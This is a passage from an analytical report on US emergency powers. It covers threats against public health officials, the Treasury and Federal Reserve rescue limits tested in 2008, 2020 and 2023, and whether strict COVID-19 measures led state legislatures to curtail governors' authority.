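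Harassment is itself exhausting, so it cannot be fully separated from burnout as a cause of departures. Karen Koenemann, who resigned as public health director of the Colorado county that includes Aspen, described working twelve hours a day, seven days a week, for eight months and receiving only criticism for it. Attributing her departure to harassment or burnout alone would be arbitrary. The data support the claim that harassment contributed to some departures, but they give no reliable estimate of how many officials would have stayed without it.

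### Intentions to leave, and the federal cuts

A national survey of state and local health workers has tracked their plans since before the pandemic. In 2021, nearly a third were considering leaving within a year, and 39% of those said the pandemic had made them more likely to leave (ASTHO's *The Public Health Workforce in the COVID-19 Era*). Morale had improved by the end of 2024, and 75% intended to stay for the next year, but more than 70% had at least one symptom of burnout (de Beaumont Foundation's *Public health workers are younger, committed, and burned out*, 2025).

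The newest results come from the de Beaumont Foundation's *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026), a follow-up survey that 4,827 of the 2024 participants answered in March 2026. One in four planned to leave within a year, about the same as in 2024, but the share of workers aged 61 and over who planned to retire within a year had risen from 11% to 23%. Nearly half of all respondents said that outside politics was harming their unit's work. Because the survey went only to earlier participants, it probably missed many who had already left.

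The share who cited job instability as a reason for leaving had doubled, from 11% to 22%, though lack of advancement was still a leading reason, at 42%. The foundation ran the follow-up because of executive orders in early 2025 that targeted health organizations, their staff and their funding. In the follow-up, 41% of respondents said their unit's budget was worse than in 2024. Kirkland and colleagues add that Public Health AmeriCorps, a program that placed mostly young workers in health departments, had shut down.

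These federal cuts affect different people than the harassment of 2020 and 2021 did. *Recent trends in US government healthcare & behavioral health workforce departures*, an analysis of census survey data from 2015 to 2025, finds that departures eased in the first years after the pandemic began, then rose sharply in 2025. They rose most steeply among federal health care workers, a group that includes staff in veterans' hospitals. Few of these workers ever had the authority to close a business or order a quarantine. Their departure may weaken the country's health services, but it is not evidence that public anger at pandemic orders drove officials out.

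### Laws to protect officials

In November 2020, the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Protections for Public Health Officials* found that 35 states and Washington, DC, already had criminal laws against threatening or obstructing public officials that were broad enough to cover health officials. The other 15 had no such law or had one that left health officials out. Michigan's statute specifically protects people enforcing health laws, with up to 90 days in jail for anyone who obstructs them.

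Fewer states prohibited publishing an official's home address. By December 2021 thirteen had laws against doxing, and twelve of them protected health officials, according to the Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Protections for Public Health Officials* (2022). Ten of the twelve protected everyone, while Colorado and Oklahoma named health workers or officials among the groups they protected. Colorado's 2021 law makes it a crime to knowingly post a health worker's personal information online if doing so poses an imminent and serious threat to the safety of the worker or their family. It also lets health workers ask to have their details removed from public government databases, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Doxxing’ of healthcare workers banned in Colorado*.

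California acted earlier, in 2020, when Governor Gavin Newsom opened the state's confidential-address program to health officers by executive order, warning that threats could "chill the performance of their critical duties", according to JD Supra.

States have continued to pass such laws, but many recent ones protect politicians. Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists seven states that added protections in 2026. Hawaii's law should help health officials, since it increases the penalty for harassing any public servant over official duties and, in a two-year pilot, lets public employers seek restraining orders on behalf of certain employees. Tennessee's law lets candidates and officeholders spend up to $12,000 a year of campaign money on home security, which doesn't help appointed health officers who have never run a campaign.

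Even a well-drafted law misses much of what officials complained about, because insults on social media are usually legal, as are many protests. One Californian described people standing outside officials' homes and shouting to their children that their parent was a murderer, which the authorities treated as free speech. Protection also depends on local agencies. Nearly three-quarters of the departments that reported harassment in 2023 received none. Davis, Perkins and colleagues found that local bodies had given protection to 47% of large departments but only 15% of small ones. None of these studies tests whether the new laws reduced threats or persuaded officials to stay.

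### Whether threatened officials issued fewer orders

Newsom's warning about a chilling effect is plausible, but no published study appears to have tested it by comparing the orders officials issued before and after they received threats. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because officials who stay in their jobs but become too afraid to use a power have in practice lost it, and counts of departures don't include them.

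The closest evidence comes from focus groups that Burke and colleagues held with nine California health officials in 2022. Seven had thought about leaving their jobs. One stopped attending board meetings in person after a man who opposed vaccines accosted the official in a car park. Another said that every friend from medical residency who had taken a public-facing health post had since left it because of threats. These accounts show officials avoiding exposure, but they don't show officials withholding orders they thought necessary. A sample of nine volunteers from one state also cannot show how common this avoidance was.

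Some officials issued orders despite the hostility. A health officer for six counties defended an order requiring masks in schools as a statutory duty in an article for Bridge Michigan, and described the threats and bullying that followed. Linda Vail, the health officer for another Michigan county, stayed in her job after receiving death threats, although she could have retired at any time.

As the Michigan order illustrates, orders provoke threats, so the officials who received the most threats were probably those who had issued the most orders. A study that merely compared threatened officials with others might wrongly conclude that threats made them bolder. A fair test would follow the same counties over time, account for the severity of each outbreak, and check whether new health officers issued weaker orders than their predecessors. It would also have to account for the state laws of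 2021, which reduced what many of these officials could order whether or not anyone had threatened them.

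## Limits on Federal Reserve and Treasury rescues, and what happened in 2020

In 2008 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) used two emergency powers in new ways. Congress restricted both powers within two years, and officials needed them again in March 2020. The limits on financial rescues have therefore been tested more fully than the laws that curbed governors and health officials, because there has not yet been another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19.

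### The run of September 2008

A money market fund pools its investors' cash and lends it for short periods to governments, banks and companies. Its shares normally stay at $1 each, so savers treat it much like a bank account, although no government agency insures it. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, the Reserve Primary Fund held $785 million of Lehman's short-term debt. The next day the fund's shares were worth 97 cents.

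Investors also rushed to withdraw money from other funds, including ones that held no Lehman debt. The Yale New Bagehot Project's case study *United States* puts the withdrawals at $439 billion in three weeks, while the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury’s Exchange Stabilization Fund and COVID-19* (2020) estimates $250 billion. The run also endangered ordinary companies, because money market funds were large buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt that many companies use to cover their running costs.

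On September 19, 2008, the Treasury offered to guarantee money market funds. It backed the guarantee with the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in 1934 with $2 billion to steady the dollar. Until then, the Treasury had mostly used the fund for short loans to foreign governments in trouble, such as Mexico's and Brazil's. But a change to the law in the 1970s had given the secretary very wide discretion to deal in "instruments of credit and securities" with the president's approval. President Bush's *Memorandum on Use of the Department of the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2008) approved the use of up to $50 billion. The Treasury's legal argument was that protecting money market funds would protect the dollar.

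The guarantee covered only money that was already in a fund on September 19, so savers had no reason to move their deposits out of banks. Each participating fund paid a small fee. A fund that claimed on the guarantee had to close, which gave its parent company a strong reason to cover any loss itself. The Treasury insured more than $3.2 trillion. No fund made a claim, and the Treasury had collected $1.2 billion in fees when the program ended a year later. Scholars still disagree about how much credit the guarantee deserves, because the Fed announced its own lending program for money market funds the same day the guarantee was announced.

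### A ban within two weeks

On October 3, 2008, while the guarantee was still running, Congress banned any repeat of it as part of the law that created the $700 billion bank rescue. The U.S. Code's *Exchange Stabilization Fund reimbursement* section forbids the Treasury secretary to use the Exchange Stabilization Fund for "any future guaranty programs for the United States money market mutual fund industry." A panel that Congress set up to oversee the rescues later credited the guarantee with helping to stop the run. But it complained that the Treasury had published no legal analysis, and it feared that later secretaries could use the fund for almost any domestic purpose with some link to international stability.

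In March 2020, investors again pulled large sums out of money market funds. On March 18, the Fed announced the Money Market Mutual Fund Liquidity Facility, which lent banks money to buy assets the funds needed to sell. If an asset lost value, the bank could hand it over instead of repaying the loan in full. Labonte (2021), in *The Federal Reserve’s Response to COVID-19*, reports that the Fed made 568 loans in the first week, to help 102 funds. Lending peaked at $53.2 billion in April, and the Fed made no new loans after April 23.

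Congress suspended the ban on March 27 in the CARES Act, its main pandemic relief law. The law also let regulators temporarily insure certain bank deposits above the usual limit, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Title IV Provisions of the CARES Act (P.L. 116-136)*. The Fed's loans were already working, and the Treasury never issued a new guarantee for money market funds.

The ban therefore seems to have done little harm in 2020, though nobody knows what would have happened if the Fed's loans had failed to stop the run before Congress acted. It also restrained the Treasury less than its wording suggests. The Treasury pledged $10 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover losses on the Fed's loans. This put the same public money at risk to protect the same industry, though it did not guarantee savers against losses.

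### What section 13(3) allowed in 2008

Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act in 1932, when failing banks had left businesses without credit. The Fed made only 123 business loans under it in the 1930s, totaling $1.5 million, and then made no such loans to nonbanks until 2008. In 1991 Congress widened the range of collateral the Fed could accept, in a change sponsored by Senator Christopher Dodd. The 2010 law that narrowed the Fed's emergency lending power also bears Dodd's name.

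The Federal Reserve Act set few conditions on emergency loans, according to the Fed's copy from August 2008. Five members of the Fed's board could authorize a loan to "any individual, partnership, or corporation" in "unusual and exigent circumstances." The borrower had to be unable to get adequate credit from other banks, and the loan had to be "secured to the satisfaction of the Federal Reserve bank."

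In March 2008 the Fed relied on this section to help JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. The Fed created a company called Maiden Lane and lent it $29 billion to buy Bear Stearns's troubled assets. The loan was in substance a purchase of those assets by the Fed, although JPMorgan agreed to bear a first share of any loss. In September the Fed gave the insurer AIG an $85 billion line of credit, secured by the company's general assets rather than particular securities. The Fed had let Lehman fail that same week. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chair, later testified that Lehman lacked adequate collateral, but the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve*, a history of the Fed's emergency lending, notes that some of the companies the Fed did help raised the same concern.

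Total lending under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008. Most of it went through programs open to a whole class of borrowers. Borrowers repaid all the loans with interest, and the Fed earned more than $30 billion. Congress objected more to officials choosing which companies to save and keeping borrowers' names secret than to the results.

### What Dodd-Frank changed

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 rewrote the section, and the Fed added detail in a rule of December 2015.

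| Subject | In 2008 | After Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Who may borrow | Any person or business | Only participants in a program with "broad-based eligibility"; under the 2015 rule, at least five borrowers must qualify |
| Single companies | No restriction | No program may take assets off one company's books or help one company avoid bankruptcy |
| Approval | Five Fed governors | Five governors and the Treasury secretary |
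| Insolvent borrowers | No explicit ban | Banned if in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding; the 2015 rule also requires 90 days of paying debts on time |
| Collateral | Whatever satisfied the regional Reserve Bank | Enough to protect taxpayers from losses, with a value assigned to every asset |
| Reporting | None in the section itself | A report to Congress within seven days and updates every 30 days; the public learns the borrowers' names a year after the program closes |
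| Duration | As the Fed's board decided | The program must end in a "timely and orderly" way; under the 2015 rule, within a year unless the governors and the secretary extend it |

The Federal Reserve's later copy of the act includes these limits. Under them, the Fed could not have given AIG its own line of credit or bought Bear Stearns's assets. The 2015 rule also forbids lending to a healthy company so that it can rescue a failing one, as JPMorgan did with Bear Stearns.

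The Fed had said it rescued individual companies because no law allowed regulators to close a large nonbank in an orderly way. When Dodd-Frank ended the Fed's power to lend to a single troubled company, it also created a procedure for such closures, modelled on the way federal regulators close failed banks. Bernanke concluded that the lending power "was no longer needed and, appropriately, was eliminated." By contrast, bans such as Montana's on vaccine requirements removed a tool without providing another for the same problem.

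Some Republicans thought Dodd-Frank had not gone far enough. The House passed bills in 2015 and 2017 to restrict the power further, but neither became law. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, said the restrictions would "essentially repeal" what remained of its ability to act in a crisis. Jerome Powell, who later succeeded her, warned in a 2015 speech that nobody could predict where the next threat would appear.

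### One facility under the new rules

On March 23, 2020, the Fed announced the Secondary Market Corporate Credit Facility to buy bonds that companies had already sold to investors. It had done nothing like this in 2008. The program met each of the Dodd-Frank tests, in some cases only because of how the Fed and the Treasury designed it.

Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin approved the program, as the 2010 law required. To qualify, a company needed substantial operations in the United States and an investment-grade credit rating on March 22, so the program easily met the five-borrower minimum. The rating requirement also kept out companies that had been close to insolvency before the pandemic. Companies did not have to apply or prove that banks had turned them away, because the 2015 rule lets the Fed rely on overall market conditions.

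Section 13(3) authorizes loans, but the Fed wanted to buy bonds. It set up a separate company, as it had for Bear Stearns, lent that company money to buy the bonds, and counted the bonds as collateral. Dodd-Frank neither allowed nor prohibited such companies. Labonte points out that the Fed "cannot make a secured loan to itself," so in economic terms it had bought the bonds.

The collateral still had to be good enough to protect taxpayers, and corporate bonds can lose value, so the Treasury invested money from the Exchange Stabilization Fund in the company. It first pledged $10 billion to each of the Fed's two corporate bond programs, then raised the combined total to $75 billion after the CARES Act. Together the programs could buy up to $750 billion of bonds. If they had bought that much and the bonds had lost 5% of their value, or $37.5 billion, the Treasury would have borne the whole loss.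 The Fed would have lost money only if losses had passed 10%.

This arrangement protected the Fed, but the Treasury's money comes from taxpayers too, so the Congressional Research Service doubted whether the arrangement served the purpose of the collateral rule. The statute also doesn't require the Treasury to contribute. Brookings' *What’s next for the Treasury-Fed COVID-19 lending facilities?* (2020) points out that the Fed could have protected taxpayers in other ways, such as by balancing riskier loans against the rest of its portfolio.

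The Fed also published its purchases, which totaled more than 1,300 bonds and bond funds. The program was due to end in September 2020, but that July the U.S. Treasury (2020) announced that Mnuchin had approved an extension to December 31. By then it was clear that the Fed would need only a small part of the money. The bond purchases reached $14.1 billion, less than 2% of the limit, and the other corporate program, which was set up to buy new bonds directly from companies, made no purchases.

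The program may have helped even though it was little used. Investors were more willing to buy corporate bonds once they knew the Fed would buy them too, and companies sold a record amount in 2020. But the Fed was also cutting interest rates, buying huge quantities of government debt and lending to other markets, so it is hard to say how much this one announcement achieved. Labonte adds that once markets had calmed, private lenders often offered better terms than the Fed's programs.

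### Mnuchin ends the programs

The CARES Act set aside at least $454 billion to support Fed lending. Five of the Fed's nine emergency programs relied on that money: the two for corporate bonds, one for state and city debt, the Main Street program for mid-sized businesses, and the Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility (TALF), which supported consumer and business loans. Under the act, the Treasury's authority to make new loans and investments ended on December 31, 2020.

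On November 19, about two weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election, Mnuchin told Powell that Congress had meant all five programs to stop on December 31, 2020. He asked the Fed to return $429 billion (U.S. Treasury, *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities*, 2020) and to extend the other four programs by 90 days. Powell agreed the next day to return the unused money (*Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities*, 2020), although the Fed did not think it was the right time to end the programs.

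Mnuchin's reading of the CARES Act was weak. The deadline applied to new investments by the Treasury, while the Fed's power to lend came from section 13(3). The Treasury had already invested more than enough to cover the roughly $41 billion that the five programs had outstanding at the end of the year, so they could have continued without new money. But Mnuchin could close them without relying on the CARES Act, because the Fed's rules required his approval for an extension.

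Use of the four programs he extended was falling, while lending under the five he closed rose until the end, perhaps partly because borrowers hurried to meet the deadline. The closures did little visible damage. Credit markets stayed open in the following months, and the program for states and cities had bought only four bonds, from Illinois and New York's transit authority.

### Toomey's provision

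A new secretary could have reversed Mnuchin's decision. Senator Pat Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, wanted to prevent that, and his demand nearly held up a pandemic relief package of about $900 billion in December 2020. Democrats accused him of weakening the Fed just before Biden took office. Senator Elizabeth Warren told PBS that the dispute was about "existing authorities that the Fed has had for a very long time."

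Toomey's best argument was about who should decide to spend public money. The House had passed a bill that would have required the Fed to lend to states and cities for ten years at 0.25% interest, whether or not they could borrow elsewhere. In a speech in the Congressional Record's *Coronavirus* (2020), he argued that this would turn the Fed into a "lender of first resort" and expose it to political pressure over whom to help. He thought Congress itself should vote on aid to struggling industries, as it was about to do. His argument was a good reason to reject the House bill but a weaker one for restricting the existing programs, which charged higher rates and which the Fed and Treasury did not have to run on the House's terms.

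He also wanted to use the unspent $429 billion for "other, better purposes." But Labonte reports that, according to the Congressional Budget Office, taking the money back would not reduce the deficit. It therefore would not offset the cost of new relief.

The two sides reached a compromise late on December 19. Roll Call's *Breakthrough seen on coronavirus relief bill with Fed lending compromise* (2020) reports that Toomey dropped his demand to bar similar programs, and that Democrats accepted a ban on duplicates. President Trump signed the law on December 27. It had three main effects:

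- The government took back the $429 billion.
- The Fed could make no new loans through the five programs after December 31, apart from some Main Street loans already in progress.
- The Treasury may not use the Exchange Stabilization Fund for a future program that is "the same as" one of the five, except TALF, which the Fed had first created in 2008.

Two days after the compromise, Toomey entered his interpretation of "the same as" into the Congressional Record (2020). He wrote that any program with the same purpose would be the same program, so the Fed would need Congress's approval before it bought corporate bonds or lent directly to cities again. By contrast, *Unlucky*, an analysis by the law firm White & Case, argued that the ban covers only exact copies and hardly restricts the Fed.

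Toomey had a point that a ban on exact copies would be almost useless, because the Fed could avoid it by changing a single loan term. But he had given up broader wording to get a deal, and his later explanation of the text could not restore it. The law also restricts the Exchange Stabilization Fund, not the Fed, and a separate section preserves the Fed's other powers under section 13(3). So even if Toomey was right about "the same as," the Fed could start a similar program with the secretary's approval and some other protection against losses, such as more collateral or private lenders bearing the first losses, as JPMorgan did in 2008.

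### The programs of 2023 and 2025

The Fed used section 13(3) again on March 12, 2023, two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Its Bank Term Funding Program let any bank borrow for up to a year against government bonds and similar securities. Rising interest rates had pushed the market price of many of these bonds well below face value, but the Fed lent against the full face value. The Treasury approved the program and offered up to $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund to cover losses. Lending peaked at more than $160 billion in early 2024, and the Fed stopped making new loans that March.

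Neither the 2010 limits nor Toomey's provision blocked the program, because it was open to every bank and unlike any of the five that Congress had closed. The program also showed how flexible the collateral rule is. Dodd-Frank requires the Fed to assign a value to collateral, but does not require that value to be the market price.

The Exchange Stabilization Fund also remained available for its older uses. In October 2025 the Treasury drew on it for a $20 billion currency swap with Argentina's central bank. Congress had restricted the fund twice in 12 years, each time banning only the domestic use that had just caused controversy.

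### Too tight, accountable or too broad

Some of the officials who fought the 2008 crisis thought Congress had gone too far. In *Firefighting* (2019), Bernanke and two former Treasury secretaries, Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner, warned that their successors would have fewer tools for stopping a panic. The events of 2020 are only partial evidence against that warning. The Fed revived its main 2008 programs within days and went well beyond them, but no company like AIG was about to collapse, so the ban on rescuing a single company went untested. Nobody has tried the substitute procedure on a large nonbank either, and regulators might hesitate to use it for the first time in the middle of a panic.

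Publishing borrowers' names could also deter companies from taking emergency loans, because they may fear that creditors will see the loans as a sign of weakness. This stigma was not a major problem in 2008, when borrowers expected secrecy. It may have reduced demand in 2020, but the quick recovery of private lending explains the low borrowing at least as well.

There is better evidence that the limits made officials more accountable. The Fed obtained the Treasury's approval for every program and disclosed far more than it had in 2008. Congress provided the aid for particular industries through the CARES Act, which included up to $25 billion for passenger airlines, $4 billion for cargo carriers and $17 billion for companies important to national security. Critics of the 2008 rescues had wanted this division of work, in which elected lawmakers choose whom to favour and the Fed supports markets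 in general.

The approval rule did not slow the response in March 2020, when Mnuchin and the Fed agreed. In November it let Mnuchin, with two months left in office, end programs the Fed wanted to keep. People who dislike his decision may still think that an elected administration should have a say. Brookings, which rejected Mnuchin's legal reasoning, called the Treasury's involvement "no threat to Fed independence." But the rule makes emergency lending depend on the judgement of one official, who could also refuse during a panic.

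The third verdict is that the limits made rescues larger. If the Fed may not help one company, it has to help a whole class, including companies that need no help. The bond program did this when it bought the debt of hundreds of companies that had not asked for support. The Fed's reach also grew from one crisis to the next, as Higgs's ratchet thesis would predict. In 2020 it bought corporate bonds and city debt, which it had not done in 2008.

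Lending under section 13(3), however, peaked at $197 billion in 2020, little more than a quarter of the 2008 peak, and most of the 2008 programs were also broad. The pandemic probably did more than Dodd-Frank to widen the Fed's reach, because it cut off the income of ordinary businesses and cities, whereas the 2008 crisis began among financial companies.

A more serious criticism is that the limits did not stop this expansion. Dodd-Frank requires emergency lending to provide "liquidity to the financial system." *The Fed's Emergency Lending Evolves* (Sablik, 2020) summarises the argument of the law professor Lev Menand, who thought loans to businesses and cities broke that rule. If such loans count as support for the financial system, he wrote, then any loan would, and the words that Congress added in 2010 "have no meaning." In 2020 Congress left the rule unchanged and declared in the CARES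 Act that the programs it was funding had the required purpose.

### How much depended on Congress

The Fed had announced six programs by March 23, 2020, four days before the CARES Act became law. When its emergency lending peaked on April 15, all of the money was in three programs that did not use CARES Act funds. These were for money market funds, commercial paper and large securities dealers. Under Dodd-Frank, the Fed could still create all three with only the Treasury's approval.

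Congress mattered more for the size of the later programs. In February 2020 the Exchange Stabilization Fund held about $23 billion in dollar assets, and by late March the Treasury had pledged $50 billion from it. The Treasury could have raised more by selling the fund's other holdings to the Fed, but not nearly enough to support the programs that followed. The CARES Act let the Treasury pledge $215 billion in total. It invested $114 billion of this, and by January 2021 it needed only about $52 billion to cover the remaining loans. A much smaller appropriation would have covered the lending, but it might not have reassured investors. Some of the calm in late March may have come from investors expecting Congress to act soon.

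Congress had been less reliable in 2008. The House voted down the bank rescue on September 29, stock prices plunged, and the law passed four days later. In 2020 the Senate approved the CARES Act on March 25, ten days after the Fed's first emergency measures, and the president signed it two days later. Both parties wanted a bill, and few people blamed the pandemic on the companies that needed help. If voters had seen the programs as another rescue of reckless bankers, the Treasury might have had to rely for weeks on what was left in the Exchange Stabilization Fund, without the power to guarantee money market funds.

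## Did aggressive action cause the curtailment?

Congress banned guarantees for money market funds two weeks after the Treasury offered one, almost certainly in response. The state laws of 2021 are harder to explain. Legislatures limited governors' emergency powers after governors had used them heavily, but this does not show that heavier use led to stronger limits. If it had, the governors who imposed the harshest restrictions should have lost the most authority.

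### A study of all fifty states

Zhang, Warner and Meredith (2023), in *Factors limiting US public health emergency authority during COVID-19*, examined which states passed laws limiting emergency health authority in 2021 and 2022. They tested five characteristics that might explain why some states did and others did not:

- the state's policy response to COVID-19
- Republican control of the state government
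- the professionalism of the legislature, which usually means how long it sits and how well it pays and staffs its members
- the autonomy of local governments
- the state's record of preempting local rules on subjects other than COVID-19

Zhang and colleagues reported in an August 2023 summary that the legal data came from the Center for Public Health Law Research and the pandemic policy data from Oxford University's COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. The tracker's stringency index runs from 0 to 100. *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens’ mobility during the first period* explains that the index combines measures such as school and workplace closures, limits on gatherings and stay-at-home rules.

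Zhang and colleagues used t-tests, which check whether the averages of two groups differ by more than chance would explain. They also fitted a generalised structural equation model, which estimates several linked equations together. A limit on authority can be the outcome in one equation and a possible influence on death rates in another.

States with a Republican governor and Republican majorities in the legislature had greater odds of limiting authority at every level the study examined, from the governor to local health officials. States with more professional legislatures limited authority less often. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the limits came mainly from politicisation and from competition between governors and legislatures, "rather than pushback against the COVID-19 public health response."

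A simple count supports the finding on party. Moran-McCabe and Baumle list 21 states that had new limits in effect by May 2022. The list includes 15 of the 23 states where Republicans had unified control in 2021, but only six of the other 27.

The claim about competition between the branches is more of an interpretation. None of the five characteristics directly measures conflict between a governor and a legislature. Party control is a poor measure of how often they fought, because they can fight even when the same party controls both, as Governor DeWine and Ohio's Republican lawmakers did.

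The finding that strictness did not matter is weaker still. Fifty states are a small sample, and Democratic states tended to have stricter rules, so the effects of strictness and party are hard to separate. Governors who expected trouble from their legislatures may also have imposed milder restrictions, which would hide a real effect. Anger at restrictions could also have produced laws mainly where Republicans had the votes to pass them, in which case both the anger and party control would help explain the laws.

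### Which governors lost power

Other scholars describe the politics differently. Legislatures pushed back "particularly — albeit not only" where the governor belonged to the other party, according to Briffault (2023), in *States of Emergency*. Schwab likewise emphasizes Republican legislatures that faced Democratic governors. Much of the disagreement with Zhang and colleagues disappears once the states are grouped by who governed them in 2021:

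| Government in 2021 | Number of states | With new limits, from Moran-McCabe and Baumle's list | Where the governor lost power, from Schwab's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Republican | 23 | 15 (65%) | 11 (48%) |
| Democratic governor, Republican legislature | 7 | 3 (43%) | 4 (57%) |
| Unified Democratic | 15 | 2 (13%) | 1 (7%) |
| Other divided governments | 5 | 1 (20%) | 0 |

Most states that limited authority had unified Republican governments, partly because so many states had them. But on Schwab's list, a Democratic governor facing a Republican legislature was slightly more likely to lose power than a Republican governor. Moran-McCabe and Baumle's list gives the opposite result because it includes limits on health officials and leaves out Pennsylvania's constitutional amendment and the loss of Michigan's 1945 act. With those two states added, 71% of the states with a Democratic governor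 and a Republican legislature limited authority, up from 43%. Pennsylvania and Michigan also have full-time legislatures, so leaving them out may understate how often professional legislatures limited authority.

Briffault was also writing about conflict in general, including lawsuits, while Zhang and colleagues counted laws. A Democratic governor could veto a bill, so a bitter fight might produce no law. Wisconsin's governor vetoed a bill barring health officials from mandating vaccines, and Michigan's governor vetoed a 28-day limit on emergency orders. Republican governors signed such bills more often. Davis and colleagues found that 24 of the 27 bills on governors' powers that became law in 2021 were not vetoed. Legislatures passed the other three over vetoes, two in Kentucky and one in Ohio.

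*The 8 states where the pandemic has shifted the balance of power*, an early tally in The Fulcrum, found that one party controlled both the legislature and the governorship in five of the eight states (three Republican, two Democratic), which surprised reporters. Colorado was one of the five, and its law only required the governor to keep lawmakers informed, so the tally includes some very mild measures.

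Montana fits neither account neatly. Its 2020 restrictions came from a Democratic governor, Steve Bullock, but the limits on emergency powers became law in 2021 under his Republican successor, Greg Gianforte. The table lists this as a Republican legislature limiting a Republican governor, although lawmakers were reacting to a Democrat's actions.

### Strict and lenient states

A stay-at-home order in the spring of 2020 is a crude measure of a governor's strictness, but it is easy to check. *Following the Science?*, a study of these orders, counts 42 governors who issued one. Other counts reach 43, probably because they include Oklahoma, where the order covered only older and vulnerable people. The table below combines the 42 with Moran-McCabe and Baumle's list.

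| | New limits by May 2022 | No new limits on the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay-at-home order (42 states)** | 17: Alabama, Alaska, Arizona, Florida, Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Montana, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York, Ohio, South Carolina, Tennessee, Texas | 25: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Michigan, Minnesota, Mississippi, Missouri, Nevada, New Mexico, North Carolina, Oregon, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia, Washington, West Virginia, Wisconsin |
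| **No statewide order (8 states)** | 4: Arkansas, North Dakota, Utah, Wyoming | 4: Iowa, Nebraska, Oklahoma, South Dakota |

Limits are slightly less common among the states that issued orders (40%) than among those that did not (50%). If harsher action brought limits, they should be more common in the states with orders. Counting Pennsylvania and Michigan as limited raises the share among states with orders only to 45%.

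But all eight states without an order had unified Republican governments, so this comparison partly reflects party. Of the 15 unified Republican states that issued an order, 11 (73%) passed limits, compared with four of the eight that did not. With party held constant, the stricter states were therefore more likely to limit authority.

The result is similar for mask mandates. Eleven states never had a statewide mandate: Alaska, Arizona, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, South Carolina, South Dakota and Tennessee. All but Alaska had unified Republican governments. Five of those ten passed limits, compared with ten of the 13 unified Republican states that had a mandate.

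These differences are some evidence that heavy use of emergency powers provokes limits, but they come from very few states. If stay-at-home orders had no effect on whether Republican states passed limits, a gap at least as large as the one between 73% and 50% would still appear by chance about one time in four.

The lenient states also passed some of the strongest limits. Wyoming, which had no stay-at-home order, adopted the ten-day limit that Schwab cites as the shortest. Utah, which also had no such order, was the only state to restrict both state and local health officials on four points: whether they could issue emergency orders, how long the orders lasted, what they covered and who could end them. Hawaii and Maine, which had comparatively strict rules in 2020, are not on the list. Both had Democratic governors and legislatures. New Jersey, also under Democratic control, passed a mild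 limit that prevented the state's COVID-19 orders from being stricter than the federal CDC's recommendations.

Evidence from two of the most lenient states supports the view that aggressive action did cause the curtailment. Iowa and South Dakota were the only states where no legislator had introduced a bill in 2021 to limit the governor or state health officials, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research (2021). Lawmakers there had fewer orders to object to. North Dakota also had light restrictions overall, but its health officer required masks statewide in November 2020, and the next year the legislature banned such orders. Arkansas lawmakers ended their state's mask requirement by statute.

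Legislatures may therefore have reacted to a particular order that their constituents disliked, and a general index of strictness would be a poor measure of that. This doesn't explain why Kansas and Montana passed new protections for gun owners in emergencies, since Schwab says no governor had tried to change gun regulations. He also says fourteen states passed such laws, but Davis and colleagues date those fourteen to before the pandemic.

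### Whether anger crossed state lines

The best reply to all of these comparisons is that people were also angry at governors in other states. A legislator in Wyoming could read about closures in Michigan and decide that no governor should have such power. If so, restrictions in strict states led to limits on governors' powers in lenient ones, and a comparison between the two groups would find little difference even though harsh restrictions had started the movement.

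There is some evidence that aggressive action caused the curtailment. Legislators in states across the political spectrum introduced 539 bills to limit public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2023). National groups spread the argument from state to state, partly through model legislation. An opinion article in RealClearPolicy (2021) praised the State Policy Network, an association of state think tanks, for taking up the cause, and cited Pennsylvania as a state whose governor could issue orders indefinitely.

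None of this measures how much the anger mattered. A national campaign can spread a law because people are angry, or because one party controls many legislatures and likes the idea. Legislatures passed most of the laws in the spring and early summer of 2021, but that timing is weak evidence of shared outrage. Many legislatures meet only in the first half of the year, and the pandemic had disrupted their 2020 sessions, so the laws would probably have come close together in any case.

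The longer timeline is more persuasive. Republicans had controlled more than twenty state governments for years before COVID-19 without passing anything like these laws. Peverill Squire, a political scientist who studies state legislatures, told CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2021) that legislators were trying to rein in the executive in a way "you have not seen much in the last generation." Party control helps explain which states passed limits but not why they did so in 2021, so something about the pandemic must have prompted the laws.

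Legislatures may have curtailed emergency powers because the emergency lasted far longer than the drafters of the old statutes had anticipated, not because the restrictions were harsh. Idaho never required masks statewide, but its lawmakers acted after the governor had renewed the emergency ten times, so they seem to have been reacting to its duration. A severe emergency that ended in a month might not have provoked the same law. Postell also points to differences in how states' constitutions and legislatures work. Lawmakers who cannot call themselves into session, for example, have more reason to want an automatic deadline. The 2020 presidential election also made almost every pandemic measure a partisan issue, even in states that had few such measures.

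### Limits and death rates

Zhang and colleagues also found that states with limits on emergency authority had higher COVID-19 death rates, but this does not establish that the limits caused more deaths. Many COVID-19 deaths came before most of the laws existed. Republican-led states already had higher death rates before the pandemic, and they differed from other states in health, income and willingness to be vaccinated. In some of them the governor would not have ordered masks or closures anyway, so a law against such orders may have changed nothing.

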